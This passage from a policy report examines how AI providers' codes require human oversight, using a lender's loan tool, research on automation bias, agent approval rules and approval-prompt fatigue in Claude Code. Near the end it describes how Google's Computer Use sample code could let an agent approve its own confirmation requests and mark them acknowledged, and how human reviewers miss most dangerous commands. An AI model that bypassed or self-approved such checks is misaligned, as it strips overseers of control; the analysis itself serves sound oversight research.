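| Independence | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Two separate checks for some biometric identification | Nothing specific |
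| Willingness to disagree | Implied by "meaningfully" | No token gestures | Active involvement | Awareness of automation bias | Analysis of the output |

None of these requirements sets a minimum review time. A duty to assess all the relevant data implies one, because a reviewer has to read a bank statement to assess it, but a lender has to work out how long that takes.

### Removing one condition at a time

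Suppose a woman applies for a loan two months after returning from maternity leave. Her income fell during the leave, and the tool treats the drop as permanent and recommends refusal. The two latest payslips, near the end of her file, show that she is back on full salary. She meets the lender's criteria. An officer for whom all six conditions hold reads the payslips, sees the mistake and approves the loan.

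Without competence, the officer reads the same payslips but does not recognise the entries for maternity pay, so she sees lower income and agrees with the tool. A computer science degree might help her understand why the tool gets such cases wrong, but it would not help her recognise those entries.

Even a very skilled credit officer may be unable to spot a wrong decision if she lacks information. Her screen shows a score of 41 out of 100 and the words "reduced income", and nothing on it gives her reason to doubt either. A longer explanation from the model would not necessarily help, since it might also leave out the applicant's payslips.

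A loan officer who is short of time stops reading before the last pages, even though the whole file is on her screen. If she reads the payslips only after the refusal letter has gone out, she can apologise and reopen the case, but the applicant may already have lost the car or flat the loan was for.

Without the authority to override the tool, the officer can find the mistake but can only leave a comment. The software sends the refusal anyway, or forwards her comment to a manager who approves every refusal in a batch. Formal authority can fail in the same way if an override requires three signatures.

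An officer without independence might work for a manager who bought the tool and has promised the board that staff will agree with it 98 per cent of the time. She may notice the payslips but feel unable to disagree with the tool because she has already reached her limit for the week. Independence can also fail without pressure from a manager. If she reads the recommendation first, she may look through the file for evidence of lost income and find it. The AI Act comes closest to a rule on this for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as faces. In general, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

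The last officer has everything she needs except the willingness to disagree with the tool. It was right about her previous two hundred files, so she assumes its answer reflects something she doesn't know. She may also dislike conflict. It takes experiments to find out whether, and how often, real reviewers behave like this.

In each version the applicant receives the same refusal, and the lender's system records that an officer reviewed the file. The lender can easily find some of the failures by checking whether the software lets officers override it and what information appears on their screens. Unwillingness to override the tool is much harder to detect, because an officer who never does so may be timid, or the tool may have made no mistakes in her files.

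The conditions can partly make up for one another. A good summary saves time, and an inexperienced officer can manage if a specialist is available for difficult files. But a summary written by the same model may repeat its mistake, so the review becomes faster but less independent. Even when all the conditions are met, a reviewer can still misread a payslip.

### Fifty-four seconds a file

Time is the easiest condition for a lender to calculate. Suppose the tool handles 1,200 applications a day and the lender employs three reviewers, each with six hours for reading files. Together they have 18 hours, or 54 seconds for each application.

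In those 54 seconds, an officer has to open the file, read the recommendation, compare it with the payslips, bank statements and credit report, and decide. She could perhaps confirm that the name and loan amount match, but she could hardly read three months of bank transactions, and she certainly couldn't call the applicant to ask about a gap in wages.

If a proper review takes ten minutes, 1,200 files need 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours. At six hours each, the lender needs 34 reviewers. Ten minutes is only an assumption, and a simple application may need less, but the number of staff rises quickly even with a lower figure:

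| Time for each file | Reviewers needed for 1,200 files a day |
|---|---|
| 54 seconds | 3 |
| 2 minutes | 7 |
| 5 minutes | 17 |
| 10 minutes | 34 |

Disagreeing with the tool also leaves a reviewer less time for her other files than the average suggests. Each of the three reviewers has 400 files and 360 minutes a day. Suppose one of them overrides the tool in 20 files, and each override takes ten minutes because she has to check the evidence and write down her reasons. She then has 160 minutes for the other 380 files, or about 25 seconds each, which is less than half the average. Her colleagues who click "agree" can finish on time. This time pressure can make reviewers less willing to disagree, even if no one tells them to agree.

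The lender has cheaper options than hiring 31 people. Reviewers could spend ten minutes on each recommended refusal and two on each recommended approval. For 400 refusals and 800 approvals, this takes 5,600 minutes and 16 reviewers. But the tool's recommendation would then determine how much attention each file gets, so an approval that would leave the borrower with unaffordable payments would get only two minutes. The lender could also use fixed rules for the clearest cases, which Anthropic's requirement does not cover, or accept fewer applications.

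The lender could also keep its three reviewers and have them properly read as many applications as they can. At ten minutes a file, they would get through 108, or 9 per cent of the total. Reviewing a random sample of that size every day could reveal a recurring fault in the tool, and the lender could reasonably argue that this satisfies Microsoft's requirement of appropriate oversight. But the other 1,092 applicants would get no review at all, so the arrangement is ruled out under Anthropic's policy, and the ICO would class those applicants' decisions as solely automated. Reviewing every application at the same pace could mean paying 31 more reviewers.

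### Whether providers should define "meaningful"

The best reason to leave "meaningful" undefined is that applications differ so much. Microsoft's code covers both recipe generators and loan tools, and a review that suits a £200 overdraft would be inadequate for a mortgage. The developer, unlike the provider, also knows its own files and staff. The older Azure OpenAI code explicitly allowed for these differences by tying the duty to "the application and circumstances", and the AI Act likewise requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk.

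A precise rule also encourages token compliance. If a provider required ten minutes for each file, a lender could leave the file open on a screen for ten minutes while the officer did something else. With an open standard, the provider can still object to this.

Strict tests also have drawbacks. Allen & Overy's commentary *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR* warned that compulsory review by a qualified person would add significant bureaucracy, and that few people could fully assess how an algorithm works. The point about bureaucracy is fair, as the 34 reviewers show. The point about expertise is weaker for most loan files. To notice that a payslip contradicts the tool's output, an officer has to understand payslips and know that the tool can misread a temporary fall in income, but she does not have to understand the model's mathematics. Anthropic's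 definition reflects this by requiring someone able to evaluate the output "in that field". The ICO's draft also expects an understanding of the system's logic, which is closer to what the law firm feared.

However, there is evidence that organisations interpret "meaningful" very differently when left to decide for themselves. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) lists "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement" as one reason for clearer guidance. In a passage quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO also concluded that employers needed more safeguards in recruitment than its evidence suggested they had. Both findings concern data protection law, not providers' codes, but many of the same businesses have to interpret both.

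Vague words are also less of a problem in a statute than in a code. Over the years, regulators' guidance and court rulings have given lenders a fair idea of what Article 22 requires. Microsoft's code gives no examples of meaningful oversight, and Microsoft decides at its "sole discretion" whether a customer loses access for a violation. A careful lender might hire 34 reviewers because it fears losing access, while a competitor hires three and can offer cheaper loans. Neither lender can tell from the code which of them has misunderstood it.

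No provider could sensibly set one review time for every application, but the case for flexibility is much weaker for the other conditions. A loan officer, a doctor and a recruiter all need to see the evidence and be able to change the result, and a provider can say so without knowing the details of their workplaces. Anthropic has done this for competence and authority, but not for information. For time, a provider could ask the developer to write down how long a proper review takes and how many files each reviewer gets in a day. A lender that wrote "ten minutes" and "400 files" would see that it was giving each reviewer about 67 hours of work a day.

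## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Suppose the lender hires its 34 reviewers and gives each of them ten minutes a file, the full evidence and the authority to overrule the tool. Every oversight clause depends on such reviewers catching more mistakes than they add. Researchers have tested this mostly on doctors and on people who choose job applicants. The results depend a good deal on how often the tool is wrong and how hard its mistakes are to see.

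### How automation bias arises

A loan officer who has seen the tool get two hundred files right has a fair reason to trust it on the next one. Checking takes effort and usually changes nothing. In 2010 the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and explained automation bias as a problem of how people divide their attention. An officer with 400 files a day has a heavy mental load, and according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), which summarises their review, people under such a load are especially likely to skip their own check.

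Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission, a distinction that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes from human factors research. A loan officer makes an error of commission when she follows the tool's wrong advice, for example by refusing a loan to a woman who is back from maternity leave. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it, such as three other new loans on a borrower's bank statements.

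Small obstacles make the bias worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The lender's officers face an obstacle of this kind, because an override takes them ten minutes.

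To measure automation bias, researchers usually plant errors in a tool's advice, so that they know the right answer, and compare the people who received it with another group. If the other group received correct advice, the difference is the harm the errors did. If it received no advice, the difference shows whether people would have been better off without the tool. Evaluating an oversight clause requires a different comparison, between the tool with a reviewer and the tool alone, which far fewer experiments include.

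### Doctors given faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is one of the most direct tests of whether reviewers catch a language model's errors. In this randomised trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Half of them got the model's recommendations unchanged, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Examiners who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice.

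The trial also allows a rough estimate of how many errors the doctors caught. Doctors given only error-free advice got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those whose advice contained errors in some cases. If the second group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, it was right in about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors. Some doctors in that group may never have seen the errors, because only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

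*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline without AI support. Correct AI support made a right decision much more likely, but incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study of mammograms in which Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. A hospital would probably not keep a tool that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the figures don't carry over directly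 to practice.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors a language model alongside their usual resources and others only the usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the 50 participants was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it. The doctors with the model could question it freely rather than reviewing a finished recommendation, but a reviewer with the final say can lose the benefit of a good tool in the same way.

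### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people recruited online to choose three of five job candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good CVs, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants had four minutes for each choice, and in most rounds they saw recommendations from a simulated AI system, some neutral and some favouring one racial group.

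For well-paid jobs, participants chose mostly white candidates 49 per cent of the time when they had no recommendations. That figure rose to 90 per cent when the system recommended only white candidates and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the researchers gave the system a moderate bias modelled on real systems, participants' choices matched it almost exactly. In some conditions, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor moved towards them.

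The four qualified candidates in this experiment were equally good, so no single choice was a mistake, and the unfairness showed only across many choices. A loan officer who reviews one file at a time has the same difficulty detecting unfairness, because a refusal that looks reasonable by itself may be part of a pattern in which the tool refuses one group more often.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment closer to the loan tool, with professionals as reviewers. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The bankers chose one loan applicant from each pair they were shown. The applicants had earlier received money in a game and decided how much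 to return, and each banker's pay depended on what one of the chosen applicants had returned. Some participants decided alone, some had support from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had support from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it as readily as the fair one, and their choices shifted against women and Italians. They did not follow either system very closely, though. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. They therefore lost much of the tool's accuracy while still taking on some of its prejudice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe participants' behaviour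 as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

The results of these two experiments may differ because the participants and tasks did. Wilson's participants had no stake in the outcome and no better candidate to prefer, whereas the bankers had money at stake and preferences of their own. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is consistent with this explanation. Nine of the experiments it covers found automation bias and four did not, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work.

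Real recruiters in Denmark did select women and men more equally than their AI tool. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at the job portal Jobindex, where recruiters can look through an AI system's list of candidates before searching for more themselves. They divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. The AI system's top picks scored 0.699. The candidates whom recruiters contacted from its list scored 0.791, and those contacted by recruiters who ignored the list and searched on their own scored 0.813. Recruiters who checked the list and then searched further came closest to parity, at 0.854 overall.

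Results were fairer for the CVs that recruiters looked at more closely. Among the recommended CVs, the ratio was 0.650 for those that recruiters only saw and 0.743 for those they opened. But recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, whereas Wilson's participants saw names that suggested race. The ratio measures only how evenly recruiters picked men and women, not whether they picked the right people.

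### The reviewer and the tool against the tool alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, conventionally a medium effect. But they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed this second comparison.

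*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same researchers, found the same pattern with mostly older systems. People and AI together trailed the better of the two by 0.23. Combining them helped when people were better at the task than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better. At the lender, a reviewer with the final say is therefore more likely to help if she judges loans better than the tool does. If the tool is better, she may do harm by overruling it when it is right.

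These averages cover many kinds of work besides reviewing recommendations, and the results vary widely between experiments. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small-scale human checks. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies gave results in the same direction.

Reviewers can also perform worse when the AI is better. Kaya and Bogers cite work by the management scholar Dell'Acqua on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a higher-quality one they did worse than inexperienced colleagues.

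Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, had argued from earlier evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies cause harm, because the promise of human review makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. He wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works.

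The Danish recruiters and the doctors who rejected planted errors suggest that it is too strong to say reviewers "cannot" catch a system's mistakes. Green's demand for proof is more convincing, and it applies to companies as well as governments. None of the four codes' oversight clauses calls for evidence that a developer's reviewers catch mistakes.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that 60 of the loan tool's 1,200 daily recommendations are wrong. The reviewers catch 40 per cent of these, which is 24, and miss 36. They also overturn 2 per cent of the 1,140 correct recommendations, which adds about 23 errors. That leaves 59 wrong decisions a day, one fewer than if the lender had not paid for the 1,200 reviews.

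The 40 per cent is an assumption, but not a pessimistic one. It is twice what the inexperienced radiologists managed and about two thirds of the estimate for the doctors in Pakistan. The other rates matter just as much:

| Wrong before review | Share of wrong ones caught | Share of right ones overturned | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 2% | 59 |
| 60 | 40% | 0.5% | 42 |
| 60 | 80% | 2% | 35 |
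| 60 | 40% | 5% | 93 |
| 240 | 40% | 2% | 163 |
| 12 | 40% | 2% | 31 |

Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more than they introduce. If the tool makes 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch must be more than 19 times the share of right ones they overturn. Reviewers who overturn 2 per cent of right recommendations must therefore catch more than 38 per cent of wrong ones. If they catch about 40 per cent, they prevent 77 errors a day when the tool gets 240 of 1,200 recommendations wrong, but more than double the number of errors when it gets only 12 wrong.

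In the first row, the reviewers overturn 47 recommendations, about 4 per cent of the total, and 23 of those changes are for the worse. A manager can learn little about the reviewers' judgment from the number of overrides unless someone also checks whether the overrides were right.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If the 24 that reviewers catch would have made people lose their homes, and the 23 they add involve small loans to borrowers who will cope, the review is well worth having. The count also depends on the assumption that the tool's mistakes are equally easy to spot in every kind of file. If they aren't, a lender can use the differences to decide where to assign reviewers.

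### What happened when researchers tried remedies

Training was not enough for the doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course. Since every participant had the training, the trial doesn't show how untrained doctors would have done. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a shorter exercise, a test of unconscious associations between race and status, before choosing candidates. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reported that bias dropped by 13 per cent. Their paper describes only a trend, because none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

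**An independent first judgement** has better support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. The loan officer would read the payslips, record "approve", and only then learn that the tool had recommended refusal, so she would at least have to explain the difference to herself. But she would also have to judge every file from scratch, which would take away most of the time the tool was supposed to save. The Danish recruiters who did best saw the AI's list first but then searched for other candidates, which an officer with a single application can't do.

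**Explanations** reduce over-reliance when checking them is easy compared with doing the task alone, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but in other experiments they increased it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several explanation formats with radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, while lists of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, as *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. A loan officer can check "income fell: see payslip, page 14" more easily than a fluent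 paragraph about affordability.

**Selective review** means concentrating reviewers' time where mistakes are likely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one version with 72 doctors trained in AI, who worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, produced by three language models from different families. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both cues together, so the traffic light may not account for all of the improvement. A mistake that all three models shared would presumably get a reassuring colour.

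More simply, the lender could have reviewers check only the refusals. Suppose that 40 of the 60 mistakes are among the 400 refusals and 20 are among the 800 approvals. With the same catch rate and the same slips as before, 31 refusals would be wrong after review. The 20 bad approvals would go uncorrected, for a total of 51 errors instead of 59. The three original reviewers would also have 2 minutes 42 seconds for each refusal instead of 54 seconds. Reviewing the approvals did more harm than good in this example because so few of them were wrong. However, Anthropic's policy would still require the lender to review them.

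**Seeded test errors** are wrong recommendations that the lender mixes into the ordinary work to see whether reviewers notice. None of these experiments tested whether seeded errors keep reviewers alert over months. The closest comparison is the hiring experiment, which included an unqualified candidate whom the AI never recommended. Participants chose him in 345 of 2,300 trials, or 15 per cent, and Wilson and colleagues dropped those trials because the participants had evidently not paid attention. In the remaining trials, participants passed this test and still followed the biased recommendations. Seeded errors therefore have to resemble the tool's real mistakes. An officer who notices a missing signature on a loan file may still fail to recognise maternity pay.

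Reviewers also rarely find out whether they were right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's. The Centre's summary of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers this feedback and monitoring the results of their decisions. It concludes that individual oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

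Another possibility is to divide the task between people and the AI, rather than using people as a second check on the same question. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that divided the work this way, but the finding was exploratory, and other features of the experiments may explain it. At the lender, the tool could extract figures from the bank statements while the officer judged whether a fall in income was temporary. She would then make the decision herself, using the tool's figures.

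### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Even if the tool made fewer mistakes than any officer, an applicant might want a person to consider her case. *TechDispatch 2/2025*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), points out that people don't always know that an automated system is making decisions about them, which can create an imbalance of power. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the EU AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as freedom from discrimination.

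The woman back from maternity leave can contest the refusal if she can show her new payslips to a person. The lender is accountable to her if someone can say why it refused and has to stand by the answer, although this can also leave a junior officer with the blame for a faulty tool. She may also feel that a decision about her home deserves another person's attention whatever the error rate, which is a claim about dignity that experiments on accuracy cannot refute.

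Accuracy is also hard to establish in lending. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that judging whether a decision is biased requires knowing the true outcome. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have, so its records can't show how many wrong refusals the reviewers missed. The paper also notes that oversight under the Act extends to fundamental rights, and a reviewer can still see that a refusal treated someone unfairly, for instance because the tool counted maternity leave against her.

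These reasons favour a different kind of review from the kind that catches many errors. An officer who clicks "agree" after 54 seconds gives the applicant no hearing and cannot give her reasons for the decision. A few officers who took calls from refused applicants, read new evidence and reopened cases would do more to help applicants contest decisions than dozens who approved files internally. Under Anthropic's policy, these officers could supplement the earlier review but not replace it.

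The applicant also cannot count on the reviewer to take her side. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, the professionals said that they added value by assessing a candidate's particular situation. They also said that they represented their employer and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. At a lender, that guidance would have to come from the managers who bought the tool.

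## Human approval in applications that act on their own

The loan officer in the earlier examples reviews one recommendation for each file. Suppose the lender replaces its tool with an agent, software in which the model chooses and carries out a series of actions. The agent opens the loan application, orders a credit report, emails the applicant about a missing payslip, copies figures into the loan system and, once the loan is approved, pays out the money. If each file takes forty steps, 1,200 applications a day add up to 48,000 steps. The lender's three reviewers have a combined 18 hours a day, which leaves 1.35 seconds to review each step.

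Most of those steps don't need a person's approval. Opening a file harms nobody, and someone can correct a wrongly copied figure later. But the lender can't take back an email that sends one applicant's bank statements to another, and money paid into the wrong account may be gone within minutes. A bad recommendation does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent may take ten more steps based on a mistake before anyone checks its work.

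The harm can also come from a combination of steps. Changing the account number on a file and paying out a loan are both routine. An officer who approves each separately may not notice that together they send the money to a stranger.

### What the codes ask of software agents

In its section on autonomous systems, Microsoft asks for a human on the loop for any system that can decide and act with "limited to no human intervention". It emphasizes control over sensitive or irreversible actions that may do harm. Customers must also have ways to warn of failures and correct them, and must document what the system can do, its limits, and how it decides and acts. For the lender, this could mean a screen showing the day's payouts, an alarm when they jump, a procedure for recalling payments and a written description of the agent.

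That section does not require a person to approve any step in advance, but under the rest of the code Microsoft could still object to large payouts that nobody checks.

OpenAI's change from "decisions" to "actions" affects agents in practice. Under the 2025 wording, an officer who approved a loan had reviewed the decision, and the payment merely carried it out. OpenAI now names transactions and submissions as well, so the lender has to ask whether the payment needs its own review. OpenAI doesn't say whether one review can cover both, but it reasonably could if the officer sees the amount and the account number and the agent can't change either afterwards. Scrolling through a file or opening a web page doesn't materially affect anyone, so the clause doesn't require a review of each such step.

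OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) sets separate rules for people who use the company's own agent. It forbids them to automate stock trading and other investment transactions, with no exception for human involvement. A user who approves every trade might argue that she hasn't automated anything. The 2026 policy is easier to apply to her because it permits high-stakes financial actions that a person reviews.

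Anthropic's policy has only a short clause on software agents, which makes whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for ensuring that its actions comply with the policy, including those it takes through browsers and connected systems. The clause doesn't specify which actions need approval, so the lender has to apply the rules on high-risk recommendations. Those rules require a qualified officer to review the recommendation to lend, but they don't require another review when the agent carries out her decision. The lender could therefore let the agent pay out approved loans unchecked, whereas OpenAI's policy may require it to check the payments too.

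### Rules for physical equipment

For hardware, Anthropic is much more demanding. Its rules apply when equipment acts on the model's output without human approval and could hurt someone. Anthropic lists six kinds of physical action:

- moving through space where people may be present;
- applying force that could injure;
- controlling hazardous energy or materials;
- acting on the human body;
- controlling safety systems such as alarms and emergency shutoffs;
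- running industrial processes in which a fault could injure workers or the public.

When Claude steers a warehouse cart, for example, a qualified person must be able to watch the cart and stop it at any time. The cart must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The cart itself, or a controller that works independently of the model's output, must enforce limits on speed or operating area.

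The stop button isn't enough. At two metres a second, a cart travels three metres in the second and a half that the supervisor takes to react. Her button won't save a worker who steps out two metres ahead, but a lower speed limit might. The limit also holds if someone manipulates the model through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model processes. Even if the model then orders full speed, the cart can't exceed the speed its controller allows.

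The right response to a lost connection depends on the machine. A cart can stop, but a drone that cuts its motors will fall and could hit people below, so it has to hover or land. Anthropic's phrase "hold a safe state" allows for these differences.

A developer can avoid the hardware rules by having a qualified person review the commands before the equipment carries them out. For a machine tool that cuts the same part all day, one review of the cutting path may be easier than constant supervision. Anthropic also exempts household devices that operate within the manufacturer's safety limits, if the worst they could cause is discomfort or inconvenience.

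Anthropic doesn't explain how two of its requirements fit together for medical devices. A pump that adjusts a patient's dose takes a high-risk physical action, which requires supervision and independent limits. But adjusting a dose is also on Anthropic's list of medical recommendations, which a qualified person must review first. Read literally, the policy would require a nurse to approve every adjustment by an automatic pump, which would defeat much of the pump's purpose.

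### Confirmation in Google's computer-use tool

Google has built a request for human approval into one of its developer tools. Computer Use is a preview feature that lets a Gemini model operate a browser, and in newer versions a phone or desktop computer as well. Google's *Computer Use*, the guide for developers, sets out a loop of four steps. If the lender used the tool to pay out a loan through its bank's website, the loop would work like this:

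1. The lender's application sends Google the task and a screenshot of the bank's page.
2. The model proposes an action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. A separate safety system checks the proposal and may mark it `require_confirmation`, with an explanation.
3. The application shows the explanation to the end user, here a loan officer, and asks whether to go ahead. If she agrees, the application clicks. If she refuses, it doesn't.
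4. The application sends back a new screenshot with the result. After a confirmed action, it adds a field called `safety_acknowledgement`, set to "true". The model then proposes the next action.

The model only proposes clicks, and the lender's own software performs them. Google therefore depends on that software to stop and ask.

Google's current guide lists seven categories of action that can lead to a block or a confirmation request, including financial transactions, changes to health or financial records, outgoing messages, new accounts and acceptance of legal terms. Developers can switch off some of these categories, although the model may still ask for confirmation. In Google's example, a developer switches off the check on changes to data so that an agent can archive old logs, which seems sensible. But a lender that switched off the check on financial transactions would remove the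 prompt that matters most for its payouts.

The developer's exact duty is less clear than the mechanism. In May 2026, Google's main guide said that the application "must" ask the end user, and that the terms of service did not allow developers to bypass requests for human confirmation. In June, the guide for Google Cloud customers, *Computer Use model and tool*, had the same prohibition. By September, Google had rewritten the main guide. It still directs developers to "enforce user confirmation" and to handle safety decisions whatever settings they choose, but its safety section no longer mentions the terms of service.

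The sample code changed too. The May version waits until someone types yes or no. In the September version, the function that should ask the user prints the explanation and immediately returns "CONTINUE", with a comment showing that it could return "TERMINATE" instead. The next lines set the acknowledgement to "true". The function is evidently a placeholder for the developer to complete, but if a programmer pasted it in unchanged, the agent would approve all its own requests and report each one as acknowledged.

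The contract terms from before the tool's release in October 2025 don't settle the matter. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) forbid attempts to bypass "protective measures", meaning features that block harmful content. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), in force from May of that year, repeat the prohibition, and neither version mentions human confirmation. A developer could argue that this wording doesn't cover a confirmation prompt, because the prompt doesn't block content. The guides of May and June 2026 are much clearer about the duty. A contractual obligation still applies after a sentence about it is removed from a guide, but developers are more likely to miss it.

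Google Cloud's service terms make the customer "solely responsible" for what an agent does, for choosing which systems it can reach and for "exercising judgment and supervision" when it runs in production. The customer is also responsible if it disregards safety instructions or documentation. A lender would therefore bear the consequences of poor supervision, but the terms do not specify which payments an officer must approve.

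The acknowledgement shows only that the lender's software returned "true" after Google's safety system asked for confirmation. The software could do that without anyone's involvement. If an officer did click "yes", the field doesn't show who the officer was, what they saw or whether they had the authority to refuse. A reply within a few milliseconds might suggest that nobody read the request, but a developer could easily add a delay.

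The acknowledgement also arrives too late to prevent the action, because the application sends it together with the result. By the time Google receives "true", the money has left the account. The acknowledgement is mainly useful as a record of what the developer claimed, which might matter if someone later found out that no officer had been asked.

Even an honest confirmation may not amount to meaningful review. The tool prompts the end user for consent, which makes sense when someone is booking a flight with their own money. But the loan officer is confirming a payment that affects someone else, and she can confirm it without reading the file. Google advises developers to avoid the tool for critical decisions, sensitive data and actions where serious errors can't be corrected, so a lender that followed this advice would not use it for payouts.

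### How often people say yes

Much of the recent evidence on approval prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which edits files and runs commands on their computers. When Anthropic introduced an alternative in March 2026, Claude Code still required approval by default for every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported in *The Human in the Loop Illusion* that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts at the time. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

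Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Approval fatigue resembles automation bias, but the number of requests alone can cause it, even in someone who doesn't particularly trust the agent.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show fatigue. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of commands. Anthropic accepts that most approval prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. To measure whether reviewers are paying attention, researchers have to plant errors, as in the experiments with doctors.

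In an Anthropic test described by the software blog Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a program that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and did not get worse as the session went on.

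The decline over a session is the best evidence here for fatigue. But even the fresh testers missed more than four fifths of the dangerous commands, so tiredness explains only part of the failure. Some commands may have been hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous. If so, a clearer explanation on the screen would help more than rest breaks.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because a product that interrupts people less is easier to sell. And a classifier could block 89 per cent of dangerous commands by blocking a great many safe ones too. Anthropic says that auto mode, the setting that uses the classifier, matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (sets of code changes ready for colleagues to check). That suggests the classifier doesn't obstruct much ordinary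 work, though programmers who chose auto mode may already have been more productive.

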